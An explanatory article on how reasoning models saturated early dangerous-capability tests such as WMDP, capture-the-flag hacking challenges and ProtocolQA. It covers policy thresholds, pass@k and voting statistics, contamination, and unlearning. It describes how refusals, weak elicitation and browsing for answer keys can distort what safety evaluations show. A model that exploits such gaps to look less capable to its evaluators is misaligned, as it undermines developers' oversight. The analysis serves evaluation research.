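# How reasoning models saturated the early dangerous capability tests, and what replaced them

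## What the early tests were and which decisions they served

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a person through making a biological weapon. The large AI developers run these tests before they release a model and publish results in its system card, a report that accompanies the release. In a separate safety policy, a developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it commits to stronger safeguards. A low score therefore helps justify releasing the model with its existing safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy of this general kind.

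Researchers wrote many of the first tests in 2023 and 2024 for language models that began answering at once. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good results) to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first reasoning model that a developer assessed under a policy with capability thresholds. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that o1-preview answered 73.3% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, against 50.6% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI also found that accuracy in the o1 series kept rising with more training and with more time to think. The effect of thinking time complicates testing because a model's score can depend on how long testers let it run.

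### From a threat to a release decision

Testers begin by describing a threat. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a biological attack as planning followed by a repeated cycle of designing an agent, building it, testing it and learning from the results. It divides a cyberattack into four stages, from gathering information about the target to what the attacker does once inside. In the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI (2024) used five stages for the biological case. It wrote its long-form questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous agents in national security work. Dividing a threat into stages helps testers find where an attacker would get stuck, which is where a model's help would matter most.

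The next step is to choose a proxy task, because a developer will not have a model build a weapon to see whether it can, and a public file of real weapons questions would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of dangerous knowledge, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material. Developers also need a proxy for laboratory skill. In September 2024, OpenAI was still developing full laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and in the meantime it used two sets of written questions as an early indicator of success in the laboratory.

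Someone then has to choose a cutoff, the score below which the developer will argue that the model has not reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the policy that applied to o1-preview, includes a mock scorecard that illustrates this reasoning. One entry describes a hypothetical multiple-choice test on hacking concepts, with questions adapted from the write-ups of professional security testers. If the model performs significantly below the human baseline, the result supports a Low rating for cybersecurity. The percentages in the entry are placeholders, X and Y.

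A human baseline (called an expert baseline when the humans are specialists) is an obvious threshold for danger, but it is a convention, because nothing in a quiz determines how many right answers amount to a danger. The companies' policies offer little help. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on how well they define the risk they are willing to accept, and all scored below 25%, often because their thresholds rely on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

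A released model refuses many hazardous requests, and on a test a refusal looks much like ignorance. According to the o1-preview card, for example, the launch versions refused so consistently at certain stages of the biological questions that OpenAI left those versions out of its combined comparison with human experts. Developers therefore also test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, to measure what the model could do if it did not refuse. OpenAI's nearest equivalent in 2024 was the "pre-mitigation" model, which lacked the launch version's additional safety training.

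Testers also need elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning that bring out a model's full ability. Too little elicitation produces a low score that is falsely reassuring. OpenAI gave o1-preview 12 attempts at each hacking task, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. METR, a research nonprofit that tests how well models act on their own, received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September. It could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities, partly because a little work on the software around the model had raised performance substantially.

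If the score still falls below the cutoff, the developer offers it as evidence that the model is some way from the threshold. Specialists call this an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe to release because it lacks the dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly permitted release under existing safeguards when a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and recommended a risk level. The company's leadership then made the decision, which the board could overrule. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium on biological and related weapons and Low on cybersecurity, which allowed its release.

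Only some of the tests in this process inform the decision, so a test can stop being a useful measurement without any decision having depended on it. OpenAI reported o1-preview's results on high-school hacking challenges but noted in a footnote to the card that it did not use that subset in any risk evaluation. It also ran the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP for context and left the scores out of the card.

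### What the thresholds mean

OpenAI's 2023 policy graded each kind of risk from Low to Critical. The company would release a model only if its risks were Medium or below with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if they were High or below. The table below roughly summarizes the upper three levels for the two risks most relevant here. A zero-day exploit, in the last row, is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

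| Level | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | The model gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | The model makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by saving more than half their time |
| High | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat | With tools, the model develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan from start to finish |
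| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, helps anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the whole production cycle through connected equipment | With tools, the model develops working zero-day exploits of every severity across all software, or devises and carries out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a high-level goal |

OpenAI revised the policy in 2025 and kept only High and Critical as thresholds.

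Anthropic's best-known label, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), refers to the stricter security and deployment safeguards it applies once a model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2024 post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* set out this trigger. In 2026 Anthropic's system cards moved to two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy known weapons with catastrophic potential, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes on the policy. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic first described it in terms of help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3 of the policy, a model meets CB-2 if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout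 the development of such a weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though the new wording looks more demanding.

Google DeepMind introduced critical capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These are levels of ability at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

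Despite their different labels, the second half of OpenAI's High level for weapons, the trigger for ASL-3, and CB-1 all describe about the same threshold, at which a model gives real help towards a weapon to someone with modest training. A biology test meant to inform a release decision has to provide evidence of how much the model would help that person, but most of the early tests measured the model alone.

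### Three families of early test

The best-known test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues published in March 2024. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options, and cost more than $200,000 to write. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. A harmless question in the same format would be "Which part of a cell produces most of its energy?", with the nucleus, the mitochondria, the ribosomes and the cell wall as the choices. The real questions are much harder, around the level of expert virology. Li and colleagues also wanted to use WMDP to test unlearning, a technique for removing selected knowledge from a trained model, which they hoped would lower scores.

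Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) test hacking by having the solver recover a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, June 2023) turned easy challenges from picoCTF, a competition for school students, into a test for language models. The model receives a description of the challenge and types commands into an isolated Linux machine. It reads the output, tries again if necessary, and submits an answer. The set, called InterCode-CTF, began with four tasks and later grew to 100. A typical beginner's puzzle supplies a file containing one line of text in which every letter has been shifted thirteen places along the alphabet. The solver works out the shift and reverses it to read the flag.

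A protocol is the written procedure for a laboratory experiment, and protocol questions are about what went wrong with one or how to fix it. The set that appears most often in system cards is ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 biology benchmark called LAB-Bench. OpenAI used 108 ProtocolQA questions for o1-preview. In an invented example, a student spreads harmless gut bacteria on a nutrient plate, leaves it overnight at 4°C and finds no growth. The question is which change would fix this, and the right option is to keep the plate at 37°C. Such questions test some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing the work and rarely write down, but the multiple-choice format limits how much they can capture.

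All three sets of tests were designed before reasoning models appeared. People sometimes call them "pre-2024" evaluations, though only InterCode-CTF is older than 2024. Within about a year of o1-preview's release, reasoning models had come close to the top score or outscored the human experts on several such tests.

### Why the cheap tests came first

None of the three kinds of test needs a human grader, because a program compares the chosen option or submitted flag with the stored answer. Automatic grading suited the frequent testing that developers had planned. In its 2023 policy, OpenAI committed to running evaluations before, during and after training, including on checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through) and whenever effective compute, a measure of the computing resources behind a model, had more than doubled. A company would probably struggle to keep to that schedule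 if each test needed a panel of scientists.

OpenAI did run tests with people for o1-preview, and they took a lot of work. Forty-four biology experts made 5,575 comparisons between answers from several versions of its models and answers from human specialists, and in a separate exercise six experts worked with the model for a week. Automatic public tests also appealed to outsiders. Li and colleagues complained that developers' own evaluations were private and manual, and covered so few routes to harm that a low score guaranteed little. Anyone could run WMDP, and its questions covered a wider range.

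A low score also used to be nearly conclusive. A model that does not know the basic facts of virology is unlikely to be much use to someone trying to make a virus, so a developer whose model failed a knowledge quiz had little reason to pay for a laboratory study. But Li and colleagues said explicitly that a high score on WMDP would not make a model unsafe, since it might still lack "the reasoning ability to combine the knowledge" into the steps that a weapon requires. Six months after their paper, OpenAI released a model that it had trained to reason through problems step by step.

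## How a test stops being informative

Developers call a test saturated when its scores have stopped being useful, but they use the word for at least three situations. Models may be scoring close to the highest possible mark, they may be outscoring the human experts, or they may have passed the cutoff, so that the developer can no longer use the result to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A test can reach one of these points without reaching the others, and only the cutoff directly affects a release decision.

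### Ceiling, experts and cutoff

Scores near the ceiling make it hard to compare models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an example. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs programs, scored at least 98.8% in every category of a test of whether models avoid producing disallowed content. OpenAI wrote that the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes, and it introduced a harder one on which the same model scored between 80% and 99%. High scores are good news on a test of safe behaviour, but on a test of dangerous ability they leave the tester unable to tell a strong model from a much stronger one.

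A model can outscore most experts on a test and still have plenty of room to improve. OpenAI has more than one expert baseline for its unpublished set of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that the median expert scored 57% and that the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a web research tool, adds that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. The deep research model scored 68% without web access and 72% with it. Both scores are higher than most individual experts' but lower than the consensus score, so whether the model passed "the expert baseline" depends on which baseline the tester picks.

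Whether a score has passed the cutoff depends on the decision being made. With web access, the deep research model solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI judged that the model's hacking results met the indicator for Medium risk but not the one for High. They could no longer support a Low rating, but they still supported the claim that the model was below High. Meeting an indicator prompted OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to look more closely before it settled on a risk level, but it does not prove that a model is dangerous.

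A test can also stop being useful for a decision while scores are still low. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, for example, described the company's long-form biological questions as near saturation once a model without refusal training had either doubled GPT-4o's pass rate or exceeded 20% on four stages of an attack. To see how this could be reasonable, suppose a test has 50 questions, each about a point where an untrained person would otherwise get stuck, and the developer decides that a model answering more than five of them could give real help. A model that answers 11 scores 22%. Testers could still use the other 39 questions to compare models for years, but the developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is unable to give real help.

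### What a high percentage means

On a test with four options, a model that knows nothing still averages 25%. If a model knows the answer to some share of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is that share plus a quarter of the remainder. Rearranging gives:

share known = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing on four-option questions turns a score of 90% into (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 87%. The correction is larger for lower scores, with 40% becoming 20%. It is only approximate, because a model that doesn't know an answer can often rule out some of the options. If it could always rule out two of the four, it would guess right half the time, and a score of 90% would mean it knew only 80% of the answers.

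Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly. If the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a model that knew every answer would score 95%, so a model at 92% is 3 points below that maximum, not 8. A score of 97% would be a warning sign, because the model would have to match some of the key's mistakes. That suggests it either has seen the key or shares the question writers' misconceptions.

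OpenAI ran into this problem with two tests of factual accuracy. Its deep research model sometimes lost marks because the answer key was out of date, for instance when the model correctly listed more children for a well-known person than the key did. Later, ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% on a set of short factual questions, below the 95.4% of the earlier o3 model with web access. OpenAI checked by hand and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading, so when scores are near the maximum, a more careful model can score lower than a less careful one.

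Test scores have sampling error because the number of questions is limited. For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The deep research model scored 90% on 1,520 biology questions from WMDP, which gives a margin of about ±1.5 points. A score of 81% on the 108 questions OpenAI took from ProtocolQA has a margin of about ±7 points. If the cutoff were 85%, the second result would not show whether the model was above or below it.

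The confidence intervals in OpenAI's system cards reflect how much a model's score varies between attempts at the same problems, but not how much it would vary with a different set of problems. OpenAI calculates them with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the model's attempts at each problem, keeping the problems fixed, and records how much the score moves. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) warned that this method can understate the uncertainty on very small problem sets, and that the intervals can be too tight especially when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and the model has had few attempts.

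If a model solves all 18 problems in a small set on every attempt, every redrawn sample also gives 100%, so the confidence interval has zero width. Yet a model that could solve only 85% of such problems would have about a 5% chance of solving all 18.

### Counting several attempts

Developers often give a model several attempts at each task, and the way they combine the attempts can move a score by tens of points. The measure called pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave what is now the standard way to estimate it. The tester runs n attempts at a task, at least as many as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is:

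pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n all failed. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks. Chen and colleagues showed that a more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is biased. With one success in 16 attempts and k = 12, it gives 54%, while the standard estimator gives 75%.

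OpenAI used n = 16 and k = 12 for its hacking challenges. If only one of the 16 attempts succeeds, a random draw of 12 has a 12 in 16 chance, or 75%, of including it. The estimate climbs very quickly with more successes.

| Successes in 16 attempts | Success rate per attempt | Standard pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 75% |
| 2 | 13% | 95% |
| 3 | 19% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 99.9% |
| 5 or more | 31% or more | 100% |

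A challenge that the model fails 14 times out of 16 therefore counts as 95% solved. OpenAI may not have used this estimator, though. In the cards for deep research and o3, the company describes its measure as "pass@12 over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt) but gives no formula. If the "best set" is the most favourable 12 of the 16, a single success would count as 100%.

Pass@12 can approach 100% even when most single attempts fail. The deep research model scored 70% on professional challenges at pass@12, but its success rate on single attempts was 29.6%. If every challenge had been equally hard for the model, that single-attempt rate would have produced a pass@12 score of almost 99%. The lower actual score suggests that the model solved some challenges fairly often and roughly 30% of them hardly ever.

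Pass@k is a fair measure only if a real user could recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues described it as letting an oracle that knows the right answer pick the best of k attempts. One of their programming models solved 37.7% of problems with a single attempt and 77.5% when the oracle picked from 100. It solved 44.5% when they instead picked the attempt that the model had given the highest average probability.

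OpenAI applied this reasoning to its own tests when it reported pass@128 on coding questions that came with checks, because the model's user could run the checks and submit only an answer that passed. It used single attempts on a test of software repairs, where the checks were hidden. Hacking is more like the coding questions, since an attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, although failed attempts against a real target may set off alarms. Someone with 12 conflicting suggestions for fixing a laboratory procedure has no such check and would have to try them.

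For multiple-choice questions, developers often use consensus@k, which takes the model's most frequent answer over k attempts. Suppose a model picks the right option 60% of the time and one particular wrong option 40% of the time. With 32 attempts and ties broken at random, consensus@32 raises the expected score on that question from 60% to about 87% without any change in the model. If the model instead favours the wrong option by 60% to 40%, voting cuts its chance of a correct answer from 40% to about 13%.

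*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) proves that, with enough attempts, the vote settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, accuracy falls towards zero as votes accumulate, as a theorem in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows. Voting therefore raises a test score when the model's most likely answer is right on enough of the questions.

Voting usually seems to help on average. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), it did better than more elaborate ways of using extra attempts on mathematics and science questions, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting with two small models on 198 hard science problems. Overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, even though voting lowered accuracy on 57% and 66% of the problems, respectively.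 Voting may well lower accuracy on fewer problems for stronger models, because they lean towards the right answer more often.

Different choices of k also make developers' scores hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, reviewed company practices and found that OpenAI reported pass@12 on hacking challenges and consensus@32 on multiple-choice biology questions. Anthropic reported pass@30 on its hacking challenges. If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, its expected score on that task is 46% at pass@12 and 79% at pass@30.

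### OpenAI's interview questions

OpenAI turned questions from its job interviews for research engineers into a test of whether models could help speed up AI research. The test has 18 coding problems and 97 multiple-choice questions. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o by 18 points on the multiple-choice questions, using each model's most common answer across 32 attempts, and by 10 points on the coding problems, using single attempts. By April 2025, both o3 and o4-mini had near-perfect scores on the coding problems, and OpenAI concluded that this part of the test seemed saturated.

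The multiple-choice scores stopped rising well below 100%. Every model since o1 had scored about the same, and the deep research model scored 78%. With 97 questions, the margin of error at 78% is about ±8 points, and two models would need to differ by roughly 12 points before the gap clearly exceeded chance (somewhat less if the tester compared them question by question). Smaller real differences between the models could go undetected. The questions they miss may also have disputed answers, or concern facts that none of the models has learned. A tester cannot distinguish between these explanations from the flat scores alone.

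OpenAI did not treat near-perfect scores on coding interview problems as a sign of danger. It pointed out that these problems take about an hour, while real research projects take from a month to more than a year. It judged o3 to be below the High threshold for AI self-improvement because the model did poorly on more open-ended tasks. The interview problems could no longer support a claim that the model was incapable, so OpenAI had to rely on other tests for that evidence.

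### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation across 60 text-based tests of language models, chosen from those in 61 reports by major developers and in widely cited papers. It calls a test saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the test's ceiling. If the top models bunch together below the ceiling, it calls this stagnation, which could describe the multiple-choice interview questions. Faulty tests can also produce a plateau. The paper's example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

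Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical error of that gap. The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the test's ceiling and does not separately test how close the models are to that ceiling, so a test can have a high index even when the top scores are low.

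By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on how the error is calculated. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as though each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For example, a test of 1,600 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% is treated as having 40 questions, so it gets an index of about 0.74 and counts as highly saturated. With all 1,600 questions counted, its index would be almost zero. When they recalculated the index using the full number of questions, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same saturation band out of five, but the ranking of tests hardly changed, so the ranking deserves more trust than the count of saturated tests.

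A test's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller error in the formula. The finding is still a concern for dangerous capability evaluations, many of which have around a hundred questions or fewer because experts are expensive.

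Two common remedies for saturation, keeping questions private and requiring written answers, made no clear difference. Tests with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 tests were private. Keeping questions private still guards against contamination, whether or not it delays saturation. Tests that required written answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

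Akhtar and colleagues left human baselines out of their definition because models that all outperform humans may still differ from one another. Their index doesn't include a cutoff score either. A dangerous capability test could therefore get a low index because it clearly separates the five best models, even if all five scored too high for the test to support releasing them.

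## Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

WMDP's biology questions left language models little room to improve even before the first reasoning model appeared. When Li and colleagues published the test in March 2024, they reported that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, answered 81.6% of those questions correctly. The reasoning models that OpenAI tested over the following year scored only four to eight percentage points higher.

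### How the questions were written

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions for Li and colleagues, based on the stages of an attack in each field. In biology, for instance, they asked about published research on making known pathogens more transmissible, a precursor to designing new ones. In chemistry they wrote questions near the boundary of sensitive material, and in cybersecurity they asked about the separate components of an attack tool. They favoured knowledge that mainly helps attackers, so that developers could remove it from a model without harming people who work on defence.

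Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped every flagged question. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, since most of the worries concerned those fields, and outside lawyers helped assess the set against US export controls. The team also left out material on how an attacker would release a pandemic agent. The finished test therefore omits the knowledge that would worry a developer most, so a model's score is indirect evidence of whether it has that knowledge.

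A revision in April 2024 cut the public set from 4,157 questions to 3,668, mostly by shrinking the biology and cybersecurity parts.

| Part of WMDP | Questions, first version | Questions, revised version | GPT-4, first version | GPT-4, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | 59.7% | 64.7% |

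GPT-4 did far worse on cybersecurity than on biology, probably because the two parts test different things. Almost two-thirds of the cybersecurity questions in the first version concern finding flaws in software and preparing to exploit them. Many of these require the model to interpret code or network data, whereas the biology questions depend more on facts from published papers.

### Scores before and after reasoning models

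The next table lists biology scores. Its last column shows how far each model had moved from 25%, the score expected from guessing, towards 100%. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B are openly released models with about 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, and Zephyr-7B is very small compared with the models of companies that publish system cards.

| Model | Biology score | Share of the range above guessing |
|---|---|---|
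| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 52% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 76% |
| o1 and o3-mini | 86% | 81% |
| Deep research, without web access | 87% | 83% |
| Deep research, with web access | 90% | 87% |

The first three scores come from Li and colleagues, and the rest from OpenAI's February 2025 system card for deep research. GPT-4 had covered about three-quarters of the usable range, and even Zephyr-7B had covered half. If a score in the sixties or seventies had meant that a model could help someone make a weapon, models that anyone could download would already have posed that danger.

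The two groups of scores are not strictly comparable. Li and colleagues made each model answer immediately, and counted whichever of the letters A to D it rated most probable. OpenAI adapted its prompts and tools to get the best result from each model. The question sets may also differ. In its card, OpenAI gives the size of WMDP as 3,668 questions, as in the revised version, but reports using 1,520 biology questions, as in the first version. It may have run the older biology questions and quoted the newer total. Any mix-up probably matters little for the comparison, because GPT-4's biology score hardly changed between the two versions.

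The reasoning models' scores differ very little. Without web access, deep research scored only about one point higher than o1, a gap that could be due to chance even with 1,520 questions. Most of deep research's lead came from searching the web.

A comparison with human experts would help, but the research on WMDP includes little data for making one. Li and colleagues used GPT-4's score as their upper reference point. OpenAI's card compares models with experts on several other biology tests but gives no expert score for WMDP. Any such score would also depend heavily on who took the test. The biology questions cover subjects including virology, the history of weapons programmes and the engineering of viruses for gene therapy, and a specialist in one might do poorly on the others.

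WMDP appeared only briefly in OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI ran the biology and chemistry parts on o1 in December 2024 but left out the scores, as it had with o1-preview. Two months later, it published the biology score for deep research and labelled the test contaminated. The biology results in the cards for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) do not include WMDP. OpenAI never set a cutoff for the test in these cards, so rising scores did not require it to change any release decision.

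### Recall without application

Li and colleagues acknowledged that a multiple-choice question may not distinguish a model's understanding of a hazardous subject from its recall of a sentence in a paper. They thought the problem could be especially bad in biology, where many questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data.

The importance of recall may also explain why reasoning models gained so little. Careful thought may eliminate a wrong option or two, but it can't supply a fact about a virus that the test-taker never learned. Gains would probably be larger on the cybersecurity questions, where there is code to work through, but OpenAI's cards report only the biology score.

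Much of the knowledge was also already easy to find. Li and colleagues wrote that several of the areas they covered under building an agent consist mainly of information that a person with little skill can get from ordinary online sources. For those questions, a high score means the model has learned what a search engine would find. The model might still save a person time or explain the material better than the original paper does, but multiple-choice questions don't measure either.

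Li and colleagues expected the objection that attackers are limited by equipment and materials, not knowledge. They replied that automated laboratories and contract research firms may make the physical steps easier in future, and that some knowledge helps people get around physical obstacles. This is a fair defence of testing knowledge, but it does not help much in deciding what to do about a model that scores 86% rather than 82%.

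WMDP scores are also weak evidence of what a released model will tell its users. In February 2025, OpenAI tested deep research with and without the launch version's additional safety training, and both versions scored 90% on WMDP with web access. But on long-form questions about creating a biological threat, the launch version refused so reliably that it scored zero on every stage involving physical work. The multiple-choice format apparently did not trigger the refusals. Testers therefore have less need for a version without refusal training when they measure a model's knowledge, but the long-form result is much more relevant to how the product behaves.

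### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its answers reach a model through training data or web browsing. Because WMDP's questions are public, OpenAI presumed that the test was contaminated, but its system card presents no evidence that the answers had reached deep research.

OpenAI compared scores with and without web access and concluded from the three-point difference that browsing had not given the model a major boost. The comparison is reassuring about browsing but can't detect contamination from training. A model that had memorised the answers would score too high with or without web access.

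Browsing can raise a score without contamination. Deep research also gained four points from web access on OpenAI's unpublished questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The answers to those questions were not online, so the model must have found useful information about the subject. Its three-point gain on WMDP could have come about in the same way.

To tell the two apart, a tester has to read records of the model's attempts. OpenAI did this for its hacking challenges, many of which have published solutions. On the college-level ones, deep research with web access succeeded on 56.8% of single attempts. When OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model found hints or solutions online, the rate fell to 39%, about the same as without web access. Some cases were hard to classify, such as when the model looked for a solution and found one to a different challenge. The card doesn't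 describe a similar review for WMDP.

A model that has memorised a test's answer key ("question 212: C") has a wrong score but is no more dangerous than before, while one that learned the fact from the original paper has the knowledge that the question was written to detect. Testers can look for a memorised key by shuffling the options or rewording the questions, since either change should lower the score of a model that relies on it. Li and colleagues suggested writing new questions from papers that came out after a model's training data ended. That would prevent a model from having seen either the answers or the source papers in training, but someone would have to keep paying experts to write the questions.

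OpenAI responded mainly by blocking sites that contain answers, building software to estimate how much browsing had inflated a score, and writing new tests that it would never publish. But outsiders cannot check an unpublished test's answer key for mistakes, and they have to rely on the developer's account of the results.

### Clues in the options

The wording of multiple-choice options can also give away the answer, even when the answers haven't leaked. People who write questions tend to take more care over the right option than the wrong ones, so the right one is often longer or more precise. Suppose a question asks why bakers leave dough to rest, and the options are "to cool it", "to dry it", "to darken it" and "so that the yeast can produce gas, which stretches the dough and makes a lighter loaf". A reader who has never baked could pick the last one.

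If the wording gives away the answer to 30% of the questions, a model that knows nothing about the subject will get those right and a quarter of the others by guessing, for a total of 47.5%. After the usual correction for guessing, it would appear to know 30% of the material. A tester can check for this by showing the model the options without the question. Any score clearly above 25% must come from something other than understanding the question, whether clues in the wording or memory of the test.

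WMDP's expert reviewers may have missed such clues, because subject experts mostly check the science and could easily overlook a pattern in the length of the options. A developer who wants to rely on a WMDP score should therefore run the options-only check first. This check matters most for weak models, because a few easy clues could raise a reassuringly low score to a middling one.

### Nuclear and radiological questions

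OpenAI also used multiple-choice questions for nuclear and radiological weapons, and these were never public. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote two sets. One has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing subjects that matter for preventing the spread of weapons. The other has 87 harder questions that call for specialist or tacit knowledge, connections between fields, and calculation.

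OpenAI found that o1 outscored GPT-4o by 20 points on the larger set. Scores on the harder set rose markedly from GPT-4o to o1-preview and then levelled off, with o1 at 70%. OpenAI later reported 74% for deep research with web access, but the harder set has only 87 questions, so the gap between it and o1 is three or four answers.

These results help interpret the WMDP scores. The nuclear questions had never been online, so leaked answers can't explain the 20-point gain, and the reasoning models must have been better at questions of this type. The gain is much larger than the one on WMDP biology. GPT-4o may have had more room to improve on the nuclear questions, and the calculations in the harder set would favour a model that can work through a problem.

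The scores had a limited role in the risk rating. For o1, OpenAI also asked nine specialists to try to get help with weapons from a version without refusal training. They held 42 conversations, of which 32 were finally rated Low risk and 10 Medium. Four had first been rated High, but other experts lowered the rating after reviewing them. The launch version refused all the prompts rated Medium or High, and OpenAI rated it Low for this kind of weapon.

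OpenAI acknowledged that it could not properly test some steps in weapons development because it had used no classified information, and it said that a full evaluation would need the US Department of Energy. In the deep research card, OpenAI added that the physical steps are especially important for nuclear weapons, because nuclear material is tightly controlled and the plants that process it are expensive and hard to hide. A model could probably answer all 87 questions correctly and still leave a would-be bomb maker without the material. The physical obstacles to making biological weapons are much lower, so a knowledge score would matter more for them if it measured the right knowledge.

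### Screening and unlearning

A low WMDP score is still informative. Li and colleagues proposed that a score above some threshold could trigger a fuller evaluation, for example by biosecurity experts. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used automated tests in much the same way, to set a preliminary risk level for 18 models from Chinese and Western developers and identify where closer study was needed. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in its "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. It said that any firmer claim would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

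WMDP biology is now almost useless for screening the largest models, since all of them would fail it and go on to the next stage. It could still save effort with small models, or with models whose developers have tried to keep hazardous material out of the training data. Even for these models, the threshold would need some thought, because the small model Zephyr-7B scored 64%.

Saturation does not affect the test's other purpose, measuring unlearning. Unlearning is meant to lower a model's score towards 25%, and a model that starts at 75% or 80% has plenty of room to fall.

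Li and colleagues demonstrated this with their own method, called RMU. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, known as activations, that the later layers build on. RMU retrains a few layers so that hazardous text produces large activations in an arbitrary direction, which the rest of the model can't use, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. The training minimises the sum of two errors:

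loss = ‖new(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α · ‖new(ordinary) − old(ordinary)‖²

Here "new" and "old" are the activations of the retrained and original models, u is a fixed random direction, c sets the target size of the scrambled activations, and α sets the weight on preserving everything else.

RMU lowered Yi-34B's biology score from 75.3% to 30.7% and its cybersecurity score from 49.7% to 29.0%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, its score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. The biology score stayed slightly above chance, which could reflect leftover knowledge or clues in the wording of the options.

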